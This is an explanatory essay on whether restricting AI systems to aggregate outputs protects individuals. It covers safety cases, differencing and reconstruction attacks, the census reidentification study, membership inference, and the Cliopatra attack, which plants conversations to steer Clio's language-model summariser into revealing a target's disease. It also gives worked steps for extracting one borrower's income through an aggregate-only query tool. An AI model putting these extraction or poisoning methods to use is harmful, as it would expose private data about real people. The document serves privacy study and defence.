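# Aggregate-only output restrictions for AI systems: can they prevent harm to individuals?

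## What the restriction is and what it is meant to prevent

An aggregate-only output restriction allows an artificial intelligence (AI) system to tell its users about groups of people but not about any one person. It also bars the system from recommending what anyone should do about a particular person. The restriction is a candidate for systems that work on loan files, medical records or police data, where a leaked fact or a bad recommendation can do someone lasting damage but the overall patterns are still worth knowing.

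Suppose a bank connects a language model to its loan records so that staff can query them in plain English. Under an aggregate-only restriction, the model is allowed to tell an analyst who asks about lending in a district that "9% of borrowers in this district default". If a loan officer asks about a particular applicant, the model must not answer "this applicant will default" or "refuse this applicant".

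Those two answers break separate rules. "This applicant will default" is an output about an individual, and the restriction forbids all such outputs, whether they are predictions or stored facts. "Refuse this applicant" is an individual prescription, meaning advice on what to do to or for one particular person, or on what that person should do. An output can break one rule without breaking the other. For example, "Applicant 4471 missed two payments in March" discloses a fact but gives no advice, while "Put applicant 4471 at the back of the queue" is advice that doesn't state a fact, though a loan officer would presumably guess at one.

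The rules also guard against different harms. The ban on outputs about individuals is meant to prevent disclosure. *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for UK government statisticians, defines a disclosure as someone learning from released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. The ban on prescriptions is meant to stop an AI system's assessment of a person from leading to a refused loan, a withheld treatment or a longer sentence.

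### Where the idea comes from

Statistical agencies have long worked under a similar rule. A census office, for example, collects answers from individual households and publishes totals. The SDC Practice Guide's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* explains that legal and ethical concerns about privacy keep agencies from publishing much of their data in raw form. Agencies have traditionally released census and social data mainly as tables of counts, according to SDCTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a European handbook for such agencies. Language models now write the summaries in some products, such as Anthropic Insights, but most of the vocabulary for describing such restrictions still comes from the agencies and from privacy regulators.

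A record is all the values in a dataset that belong to one person. In the bank's case, a record is a borrower's income, address and every payment, even if these are stored in several rows of several tables. An aggregate is a statement about a group of people that contains no individual records, such as a count, a mean or a summary of many conversations. Both definitions follow the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation.

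Published aggregates can reveal facts about individuals when a group is very small. SDCTools gives the example of a table of 70 people in one area that shows only one single woman. A second table splits the same people by hours worked and puts her in the lowest band. A neighbour who knows that she is the only single woman in the area can now tell roughly how many hours she works. Linking a record or a fact in supposedly anonymous data to a particular person in this way is called reidentification.

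The usual precaution is a minimum group size, the smallest number of people that a published aggregate may cover. For tables of business figures such as turnover, the Government Analysis Function lists typical minimums of two to five contributors, and a 1947 British law on trade statistics requires each figure to be based on at least five returns. A minimum group size is one tool of statistical disclosure control, the methods agencies use to publish figures without revealing the people behind them. Agencies also merge categories, blank out risky cells and round the numbers. The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that no method removes the risk of disclosure entirely. The aim is to make it acceptably low while keeping the figures useful.

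### Limits that are easy to confuse with it

A minimum group size does not by itself make a system aggregate-only, because the limit can apply to statistics about groups and still allow reports on individuals. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment for AI agents that query the records of 365,000 hospital patients. When a question about a patient population matches only one to four cases, the agent must return no answer and withhold the exact count. But half of the test questions concern a single patient, such as what first insulin dose the patient received after a high potassium reading, and the agent should answer these if the records support an answer.

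Other designs limit the data that the model receives. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that 128 staff used across 15 healthcare practices in England's National Health Service, covering 148,319 patients. The language model turns a question into a database query, and separate software runs that query behind a firewall, so the model never reads a patient's data. This strongly protects against leaks to the company that hosts the model, but the user can still get a list of patients. One practice manager asked for everyone aged 75 or older on 15 or more medications who had not had a medication review. The answer is a list of patients to review, which the system could not give under an aggregate-only restriction.

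The language model agent in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) works under a similar limit on inputs. It builds medical checklists from descriptions of the variables and aggregate test results, without access to patient records. A simulated attacker, trying to tell from the finished checklist whether a particular patient's record had been used in building it, scored 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is reassuring about leaks, although the paper disclaims any formal guarantee of privacy. The attack did not test what happens when a doctor applies the checklist to a patient.

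An aggregate-only output restriction also differs from a limit on action. The bank could bar its model from rejecting applications or moving money, yet still let it write "refuse this applicant" to an officer who then rejects the application. Conversely, a model that can output only aggregates might be allowed to change the interest rate for a whole district.

Other limits apply to what users do with the answers. If a loan officer reads that 9% of borrowers in a district default and then turns down the next applicant from that district, the model has not broken any rule. Only a rule that binds the officer could forbid the refusal. Some laws restrict data to statistical purposes for this sort of reason, and a contract can try to do the same. The EDPB advises organisations trying to keep data anonymous to use contract terms only as a complement to technical measures, since the parties can revise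 or disregard the terms.

### What a claim of safety would rest on

Engineers who must show that a system is safe often write a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes this as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The aggregate-only restriction closely fits one of its types of claim, the "capability-limited" claim, in which the developer argues that a system is safe because of a limit on what it can or will do.

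Some boundaries come from design choices outside the model, such as no network connection, a short list of approved tools, or text-only output. Others come from the model itself, such as when it has been trained to refuse certain requests. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as an outside boundary if a filter around the model produces it, even though the user sees the same message either way. They do not list a restriction to aggregate output. The most similar item on their list is probably the restriction to text, since both limit the kind of output a system can produce.

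The bank could enforce the restriction by instructing the model never to discuss an individual borrower, or by giving it access to the loan records only through a query tool that returns counts and averages over some minimum number of borrowers. The tool is more reliable, but it would not be enough, because the loan officer can type the applicant's income and payment history into the conversation and ask the model to judge the applicant. The bank would also need to check the model's answers before the officer sees them.

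How much evidence each of these needs depends on how it works. Lee and colleagues ask developers to support capability-limited claims by inspecting the mechanism or testing it against adversaries. An auditor can inspect the query tool's code and access permissions, and might even prove that no query returns a figure for fewer people than the minimum. A filter that decides whether free text concerns one person does not allow that kind of proof, so the bank would have to hire people to attack it. Clymer and colleagues recommend assuming that some users, and some models, will pursue the best strategy open to them, then showing that a team of testers could not make such strategies work. The result also has to stay true for as long as the system is in use, which is hard to ensure when an outside supplier can update the model without notice.

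An instruction alone is weak evidence that a model's output is actually restricted. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that a model under the same written data policy withheld personal details in one setting and disclosed them in another.

A model under this restriction may still be able to judge individuals. If it can analyse default rates, it can very likely guess whether a given applicant will default. Clymer and colleagues would call the bank's case a control argument, in which safety measures stop a system from doing harm, rather than an inability argument, in which the system could not do the harm in any realistic setting. The difference matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments early and need other kinds later. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*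 (2026) listed the open doubts about one worked safety case and found that many would defeat an inability argument on its own but matter less where the case relies on controls.

Controls can also become less reliable over time. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that they become hard to justify once a system is about as capable as human experts, because testers can no longer be confident that they have tried the best attack. These works address far graver dangers than a leak from a loan database, but the same concern applies. If a team fails to extract a borrower's record, that is weak evidence that someone with a better model would also fail.

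### The argument in four premises

Suppose that all this evidence comes in and the bank's model really does produce nothing but aggregates. It does not yet follow that borrowers are safe. Somebody has to supply the argument that connects "no individual outputs" to "no harm to individuals", and it takes four premises:

1. Aggregates do not reveal individuals.
2. Where an aggregate would reveal someone, added noise repairs the leak.
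3. Harming a person requires an output about that person.
4. Designers can draw a line between general information and individual prescription, and can keep a system on the right side of it.

If an AI system can harm a person only through an output about that person, then a system that never produces such outputs harms nobody. For this to work, the permitted outputs must not reveal what an individual output would. The restriction therefore relies on the claim that totals hide individuals, with noise (small random changes to the published figures) available where they do not. Enforcing the restriction also requires someone who can tell forbidden outputs from permitted ones.

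The EDPB accepts as a rule of thumb that many reidentification techniques are less likely to work on averages and similar statistics than on individual records, though this can depend on how much data goes into the statistics. It also warns that aggregate data may still relate to an individual if a technique exists that could extract information about them. So the assumption that aggregates hide individuals is true of some aggregates at best, and the practical problem is identifying those aggregates.

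The argument depends most on the claim that harm requires an individual output. If that claim is false, the argument fails even with perfect secrecy. One of the EDPB's examples casts doubt on the claim. A bank studies anonymised records of old loans, finds that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay, and infers that a new applicant with those attributes is a high risk. Because the applicant was never in the data, the old records could still count as anonymous in the EDPB's view. That seems right as a matter of privacy, but the applicant may still be refused the loan.

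The line between information and prescription looks clear in the bank example because the example uses two easy cases, a percentage and the instruction "refuse this applicant."

Many real outputs fall between these two extremes. A medical checklist that a model built from aggregate statistics seems to be general information because it names no patient, but it is meant to help a doctor learn something about the patient in the room.

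### Why the restriction appeals

Part of the restriction's appeal is that it is simple enough to state in a sentence. SDCTools similarly notes that group-size thresholds and merged categories are easy to implement and explain to users, although they reduce the detail in the tables.

The restriction is also easier to check than most rules for AI systems. An auditor can mostly tell whether an answer covers one person or five hundred from the answer and the query behind it, whereas judging whether a prediction about an applicant is fair or accurate requires outcomes, comparisons and some theory of fairness. Outsiders may have less information than the auditor, since the Government Analysis Function tells agencies to keep the exact thresholds for business tables confidential on the ground that knowing them weakens the protection.

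Most research is still possible under the restriction, because a researcher who wants to know how common a disease is, or whether defaults are rising, doesn't need names. The health service system that Boyle and colleagues describe gives a rough idea of what would be kept and lost. It handles five kinds of request. An aggregate-only version could keep the three that return group results (summary statistics, distributions and rates by area), subject to a minimum group size. It would lose the two that return lists of patients, including the list of older people on 15 or more medicines who ought to be called in for a review.

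## How exact totals reveal individual records

Subtracting one exact total from another can reveal a single person's data, which contradicts the premise behind aggregate-only restrictions that aggregates do not reveal individuals. The EDPB describes a company that publishes the total salary it pays to each category of employee, including €550,000 a year for engineers. The company's internal reporting shows that it has six engineers, five of whom make up the Product Engineering team and together earn €480,000. Anyone who sees both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

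Neither report contains anyone's record. The EDPB's analysis depends on who can access the internal report, because an outsider who never sees it can't subtract one total from the other. A company can restrict access to a report, but it is harder to keep someone from comparing two totals when one AI system will give both to the same user.

### Subtraction between large groups

A minimum group size of five would allow both engineering totals, because one covers six people and the other covers five. Raising the minimum offers limited protection, because the attack depends on the difference between the groups and works on groups of any size.

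Suppose the bank's model may report averages for any group of at least 100 borrowers. A loan officer can use a differencing attack to find one borrower's income. The officer first asks for the average income of the 500 borrowers in a district and gets €41,000. The officer then asks for the same average without borrowers born on 3 May 1961. Only one borrower in the district was born on that date, so the new average, €40,950, covers 499 people. Multiplying each average by its group size gives totals of €20,500,000 and €20,434,050. The difference, €65,950, is that borrower's income.

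Rounding helps only if it is coarse. If the model rounds its averages to the nearest euro, the officer's result is off by €500 at most. Rounding to the nearest €100 could throw it off by almost €50,000, making it useless.

The query tool could also refuse any question whose group differs from an earlier one by too few people. The officer can get around this rule with three questions. Suppose districts A and B have 200 borrowers each, and the target lives in A. The officer asks for the total income of A and B together, then of A alone, then of B plus the target. Any two of these groups differ by at least 199 people. Subtracting the second total from the first gives B's total income, and subtracting that from the third gives the target's income. To catch this, the tool would have to check every new question against all combinations of past ones, including questions from colleagues who might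 be sharing answers.

At least one company has sold a system much like the bank's query tool. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes Diffix, which accepts database queries and returns aggregate answers, such as the number of loans with a given status among clients with ID numbers from 2000 to 3000. Its designers knew that exact answers to arbitrary queries would allow differencing, so Diffix does not give exact answers.

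### Recovering blanked cells

If an agency blanks out its riskiest cells but leaves the totals in place, the reader can fill the blanks back in. Here is a table that the bank might publish with its smallest count removed:

| District | Up to date | Late | In default | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 371 | 39 | (blank) | 412 |
| South | 268 | 51 | 11 | 330 |
| Both | 639 | 90 | 13 | 742 |

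The missing number is 412 − 371 − 39 = 2. The "In default" column gives the same answer, since 13 − 11 = 2. To hide the 2, the bank has to blank a second cell in the same row, another in the same column, and a fourth so that nobody can work out those two from the totals. If it blanks all four counts under "Late" and "In default" for the two districts, a reader can tell only that between 0 and 13 borrowers in North are in default.

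These extra blanks, which statisticians call complementary suppression, remove much of the table. The US Census Bureau relied on blanking in 1980. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) applied the 1980 rules to the four 2010 tables that states use to redraw voting districts. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells, even though they did not include complementary suppression, without which blanking is not a provable defence.

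Blanking small counts also does not protect a group whose members are all alike. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company surveys its staff and tells line managers only how many people in their team chose each score from 1 to 5. One question asks how far the company culture encourages people to make mistakes and learn from them. If the whole team took part and nobody answered above 3, the manager knows that every member has a critical view, however large the team is.

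### Solving for the records

Besides subtracting pairs of figures, an attacker with many tables can treat every published figure as an equation and look for a set of records that satisfies them all. Working out individual records from published aggregates this way is called reconstruction.

Suppose three people on one city block have loans from the bank, which publishes three tables about them:

- By sex and age: one woman in her thirties, one woman in her sixties and one man in his sixties.
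- By sex and payment status: one woman is behind on her payments, and no men are.
- By age and payment status: one person in their sixties is behind, and nobody in their thirties is.

The table of sex and age gives three records that lack only the payment status. Let x, y and z be the payment status of the younger woman, the older woman and the man, with 1 meaning behind and 0 meaning not behind. The table by sex shows that x + y = 1 and z = 0, so on its own it leaves open which woman is behind. The table by age shows that x = 0 and y + z = 1, so on its own it leaves open whether the older woman or the man is behind. Only x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 fits both tables. The older woman is therefore behind on her loan, although no table combined sex, age and payment status.

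Any sensible minimum group size would block tables about three people, but the same algebra works on thousands of people with figures that each cover hundreds, and software can solve the equations. The operator of an aggregate-only system needs to know how many figures an attack requires and how exact they have to be.

### Too many answers that are too accurate

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this question mathematically in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their result using a database of n people. The attacker already knows some details about each person, such as age and postcode, and wants to learn one secret yes-or-no fact, for example whether the person has ever defaulted. The attacker can ask only counting questions of the form "how many people with these details have defaulted?" Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where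 α is a fraction, so with 1,000 people and α = 0.05, a count could be off by up to 50 in either direction.

Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible set of the n people, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then picks any list of guesses consistent with all the answers. Dinur and Nissim proved that if each answer is off by at most αn, this list is wrong about at most 4αn people. With errors of up to 5% of n, the attacker therefore gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

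To prove this, suppose a list is wrong about more than 4αn people. Each mistake either marks someone who has defaulted as never having defaulted, or the reverse, so there must be more than 2αn mistakes of one kind. Suppose they are of the first kind. The attacker asked about every set of people, including the set of people these mistakes concern. The true number of defaulters in that set is more than 2αn, but the list implies zero. No answer can be within αn of both numbers, so the attacker would already have rejected the list. The same reasoning covers the other kind of mistake.

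Nobody can ask 2ⁿ questions for a dataset of 1,000 people, because that number has 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim also describe a practical attack. The attacker asks a number of random questions proportional to n, then solves for the secrets with linear programming, a standard method for finding values that satisfy many constraints at once. If each answer is off by at most E, the attacker gets at most on the order of E² people wrong.

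The threshold is therefore around √n. When errors are much smaller than √n, E² is much smaller than n, and the attacker recovers almost the whole database. For a bank with 10,000 borrowers, √n is 100. If its model gives counts that are accurate to within three or four people, and answers enough questions, it is giving away nearly every borrower's default status. (The exact cut-off depends on constants that the theorem leaves open.)

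A minimum group size does not prevent the attack, because each random question covers about half the people in the database. The attacker doesn't have to name anyone either, since the questions select people by their details. Cohen and colleagues note that non-random questions about ordinary combinations of traits, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can also lead to reconstruction. Histograms, which sort people into separate bins, are safer because an operator can protect everyone with errors well below √n.

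Diffix tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than this theory suggests is necessary, but several attackers, including members of Cohen's team, reconstructed data from it. They believe this was the first successful reconstruction from a commercial system built specifically to protect the people in its database. Another team, made up of Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman, attacked Diffix in the summer of 2020 through a programme that offered rewards for breaking it.

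### The attack on the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential. It published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census in 180 sets of tables. Most of these statistics were for census blocks, the smallest areas on the census map, some of which have only one resident.

Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations, so readers could not be sure that a block's figures described the people who really lived there. It still considered the swapped file too sensitive to publish, so researchers could get only a 10% sample of the records, with further alterations and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. But the Bureau published tables for individual blocks from the same file, because it assumed that aggregation was enough protection.

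Abowd and colleagues, who worked for the Bureau or its contractors, tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 table sets. These covered sex, age, race and ethnicity, and contained about 5 billion independent figures for inhabited areas. That is about 16 figures for each of the 308.7 million residents, while each reconstructed record would have five values.

Reconstructing the record for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, takes a minute by hand. One table shows a single resident, who is White. Another shows a White man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident is not Hispanic. A block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, takes more work, but only one set of records fits all its tables. Four of the residents were White, 12 were Black and none were Hispanic. The table of sex and age contains one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the same table for White residents. A person who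 knows that a 68-year-old man lives there can therefore learn that the census recorded him as White.

To find out how often this happens, the team used software to calculate how different two sets of records could be if both reproduced the published tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, the answer was zero, so only one set was possible. These blocks tend to be small, so their 97 million residents make up just under a third of the population. Nationwide, no two sets that reproduced the tables could differ in more than 20.1% of records.

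The check uses only public tables, so an outside attacker could run it and learn which blocks they had solved. Extra tables make the check more powerful. Leaving out two of the 34 table sets reduced the number of people in fully solved blocks from 97 million to 83 million.

The solved records match the swapped file, which differs slightly from what people wrote on their forms. They give age in single years only up to 21, then mostly in bands of two to five years, with everyone aged 85 or over in one group.

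Reconstructed records have no names, so the team still had to show that an attacker could add them. They matched the records by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One list came from commercial data the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011. The other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with excellent information. The team then assigned each matched person the race and ethnicity in the reconstructed record and checked these against the person's real answers.

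The most exposed people were the 3.4 million who differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a fully solved block. With the better list, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a record and got race and ethnicity right for 2.3 million, or 95% of those linked. It found no matching record for the other million, most likely because swapping had moved or replaced their records. The paper's abstract applies the 95% to all 3.4 million, which overstates the attack's success.

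### The critics and what survives

The Bureau had announced earlier versions of these results during lawsuits over the 2020 census, including a claim that an attacker might reidentify up to 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, so a match based on one of them proves nothing.

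Muralidhar's example is an area of Laramie County, Wyoming, where 338 men aged 25 to 29 lived in 87 blocks. Thirteen of them were Black and not Hispanic. Tables for the whole area give their exact ages: one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables give only the age band, so the tables don't show which man was which age. There are 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways to assign the ages that fit the tables. Muralidhar built ten reconstructions for the 338 men and linked each one to a simulated list of identities. On average, two reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16% of the records, and no record got the same identity in all ten.

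The calculation is right, but it concerns single years of age. Muralidhar reads block, sex, race and age band from the tables and describes this as easy. An attacker who matches on age bands doesn't need the exact year. By his count, 26 of the 338 men were the only man in their age band in their block, so the 308,880 arrangements make no difference for them. His objection still holds for men who share a block and an age band with others. One block had ten such men, four of them White, four Black and two Hispanic, and an attacker cannot tell from the tables which man is which. Abowd and colleagues exclude such people from their 95%.

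Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) raised a different objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, because it did not measure how many matches an attacker would get by luck. In their simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches the Bureau had reported. Francis (2022) made a similar point in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* with an even simpler method, guessing that everyone belongs to the majority race of their block.

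Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated their match rate by letting one common type of record match many people, where a real linkage uses each record once. They also added two control groups of their own. One always guesses the most common race and ethnicity in the block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's make-up. The table shows how often each method was right:

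| People and attacker's list | Links tried with reconstructed records | Reconstructed records | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 166.1 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality list | 267.8 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed people, commercial list | 0.6 million | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, census-quality list | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

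The critics were right about the population as a whole. With the commercial list, guessing the majority even does better than the attack, so the large national totals are poor evidence that the census leaked anything.

The Bureau also doesn't count a correct guess about someone in the majority as a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified only as White in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, even if the resident had never filled in a form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach of confidentiality only if it depends on the person's own answers being in the data, and the EDPB uses much the same test.

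The results for the most exposed people are harder to dismiss. The majority guess is bound to fail for people outside the majority, so its 2.5% accuracy means little. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison. It is right about one time in five, while the attack is right 19 times in 20. The attack does better because these people's own answers went into the tables.

Ruggles has also argued that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Most records are wrong if age must match to the year, with only 46.6% matching a real response, but 91.9% match when ages are grouped into bands. An investigator could also use only the blocks whose reconstruction can be proved correct from the public tables.

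Even there, the investigator could not be certain about a particular person. Swapping had the largest effect in blocks with fewer than ten people, where 74% of the records in the swapped file agreed with the real responses. The 95% figure also applies to people whose true answers put them outside the majority, and only the Bureau can look up those answers. An outsider would have to choose targets from the reconstructed records, some of which describe households that lived elsewhere, so their success rate could be lower.

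The team chose race and ethnicity, which may seem only mildly sensitive, as an illustration. They warn that a larger attack, which they did not test, might show whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had adopted a child or had more people in the home than the lease allowed.

The remaining evidence still refutes the premise as a general rule. Publishing many exact totals for small areas can amount to publishing the records, and the Bureau added noise to its 2020 tables. A few totals over large groups that do not overlap remain fairly safe from these attacks, but the bank cannot easily limit itself to a few totals. The Bureau chose its tables in advance and could test the whole set before release, whereas a model that takes questions in plain English will produce whatever set of figures its users ask for.

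### Finding out who is in the data

An attacker who cannot recover a person's record may still be able to infer that it was in the data, which is called membership inference. In the EDPB's example, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset about the members of a rowing club and infers that Alex's data went into it, and therefore that Alex is a member.

Knowing that a person is in a dataset can also make another attack possible. The EDPB describes a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three details about a neighbour may be able to learn the neighbour's diagnosis, but only if they also know that the neighbour is one of the patients in the chart.

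To find the genes behind a disease, medical geneticists compare people who have it with people who do not, at hundreds of thousands of points in the genome, and report how common each variant is in each group. These figures are averages over hundreds or thousands of people, but anyone who can show that a person was in the patient group has shown that the person has the disease.

In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues published a test that does this. They mainly wanted a forensic tool that could tell whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture from many people, and the test worked even when the person had contributed less than 0.1% of the mixture. The same test works on published frequencies. For each variant, it measures whether the person's DNA is closer to the frequency in the study group or in a reference population. Suppose 31% of gene copies in the study group carry a variant, against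 30% in the reference population. A person with the variant on both copies (100%) is 69 points from the study group and 70 from the reference population, so the test adds one point towards the person being in the study group.

A single point is very weak evidence, since the study group could differ from the reference population by chance, so the test adds up a very large number of points. In an idealised version with m independent variants and n people in the study group, a member's average score is about √(m/n) standard deviations above a non-member's. With ten variants and 1,000 patients, the gap is 0.1, which is too small to identify members. With 100,000 variants and the same patients, the gap is 10, and the test will almost never be wrong. As with the census, the harm comes from releasing the full set of figures, each of which is harmless alone. A larger study gives more protection.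 With 100,000 variants and 100,000 patients, the gap shrinks to 1.

The attacker needs a file of the target's DNA and a reference population with similar ancestry. Without a good reference, the attacker can mistake shared ancestry for membership in the dataset.

In August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded to this threat by removing these summary figures from its public website and requiring researchers to apply for access. It made most of them public again in November 2018. The test still worked, but the NIH judged that few people would have the means and motive to use it, and that the risk to most participants was low compared with the value of the data for research. Figures from studies that their institutions consider sensitive remained available only by application.

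Judgements of that kind can go out of date. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 list membership inference among the techniques that can make a dataset lose its anonymous status. According to the guidelines, attacks on aggregates may need more computing power than attacks on records, but anyone can rent that power at a fairly accessible price, and AI agents will probably make it cheaper to run the attacks and gather the background information. The main obstacle to the genetic test is getting the target's DNA data, not computing power, and that data has become easier to get as more people send samples to ancestry companies.

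Membership inference can also tolerate more noise than reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues note that some membership attacks succeed even when the errors in the answers are well above √n, the level at which the efficient reconstruction attack fails. A bank that added just enough noise to its figures to protect its borrowers' records from reconstruction could still reveal who was on its list of defaulters.

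## Summaries of private conversations written by language models

An aggregate can also be text. Suppose the bank asks its language model to read the notes from 5,000 calls with late payers and summarise why people fell behind. "Many borrowers lost shifts when a factory closed" is a safe summary, but "Many borrowers lost income, including one who sold the town's only bakery" would let neighbours identify one borrower and learn that they fell behind on a loan.

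The Census Bureau's team could test its tables with algebra, but no such calculation exists for a sentence. Someone has to judge whether the wording could let an informed reader identify one person.

The best-documented system that writes such summaries is Anthropic Insights, called Clio until 2026. Anthropic uses it to study what people do with its AI assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that in about 0.01% of US conversations, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

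### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a series of steps, most of which rely on language models:

1. A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
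4. A model looks at a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
5. A model checks each description and removes the clusters that still contain private information.

Only the third step, a minimum group size, is a traditional tool of statistical disclosure control. The others depend on models following instructions and judging privacy correctly. Tamkin and colleagues accept that no single layer is perfect. They say a mathematical guarantee is difficult to give for free text, so they relied on testing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with private information, which they defined broadly enough to cover facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

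Anthropic also lifts the aggregate-only restriction when it uses the same tool to look for abuse. It skips the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used the tool this way to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam.

### The 2026 pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies with the tool: a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received aggregates from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May.

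The researchers had much less freedom than the loan officer in the earlier examples, who could keep requesting averages until two of them differed by one borrower. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they wrote their questions in advance and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran the studies itself, and its staff reviewed every cluster description before giving it to the researchers. Each study used its own random sample, so nobody could usefully subtract one study's figures from another's.

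These precautions made mistakes harder to find. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. It withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

Anthropic also gave the cluster descriptions to an outside team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to reidentify users. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. This exposes no user, since many unrelated people use the project, but it shows that distinctive wording can get through every step, including staff review. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to change how the model writes descriptions.

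### What Anthropic counts as a privacy harm

The Imperial team worked from a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks a system has to withstand. An updated version lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

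The attacker in the threat model knows how the system works and can use the open web and the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to 20 real people much worse if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming.

The document does not count population-level inference as a harm. If a study shows that some Claude users are looking for jobs, that is a fact about millions of people, and nobody can show that a particular person is one of the job seekers. This limit is sensible for a document about individual privacy, though it leaves Anthropic to consider harm to groups when it approves a study.

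Anthropic also doesn't count the recovery of a suppressed figure as a harm unless it leads to one of the four disclosures. In its example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The system hides the last category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration, using the same subtraction that filled the blank cell in the bank's table of defaults. Anthropic's rule seems right for frustration, because the reader still doesn't know whose conversation it was. A hidden category such as "mentions an addiction" would be more worrying if the reader already had a good idea of who was in the cluster.

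The Imperial team also considers an attacker who plants conversations in the data, but sets this attack aside as impractical. Its result therefore concerns people who can only read what Anthropic publishes.

### Attacks with planted conversations

A minimum group size relies on the members of a group being different people who are unconnected to the attacker. If the minimum is 50 and an attacker has written 49 of the 50 conversations in a cluster, the cluster still passes, and its description can reveal data about the one other person. Using language models adds another weakness, because text in the attacker's conversations can influence the models that process them.

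In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built an attack that exploits these two weaknesses and tested it on a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They created 100 synthetic medical conversations and added them, one at a time, to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn which of 47 diseases the target had. As a baseline, a language model guessed the disease from the same facts without seeing Clio's output.

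The team ran the copy with four families of language models. It left out the final privacy check, which it tested separately.

| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline guess is correct | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Attack is correct, using a text search | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Attack is correct, using a language model to read the output | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Attacker may decline to answer: targets answered | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
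| Attacker may decline to answer: answers that are correct | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack works in up to 65% of cases, which is the result for Qwen. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, and with Claude models the attacker got a confident answer for 17% of targets.

In the rows where the attacker always answers, the success rate includes correct baseline guesses, which the attacker makes when the text search finds nothing in Clio's output. With Claude, these guesses account for about half of the 34% success rate. Because the attacker is right only about a third of the time and can't tell when, the attacker learns little about any one patient.

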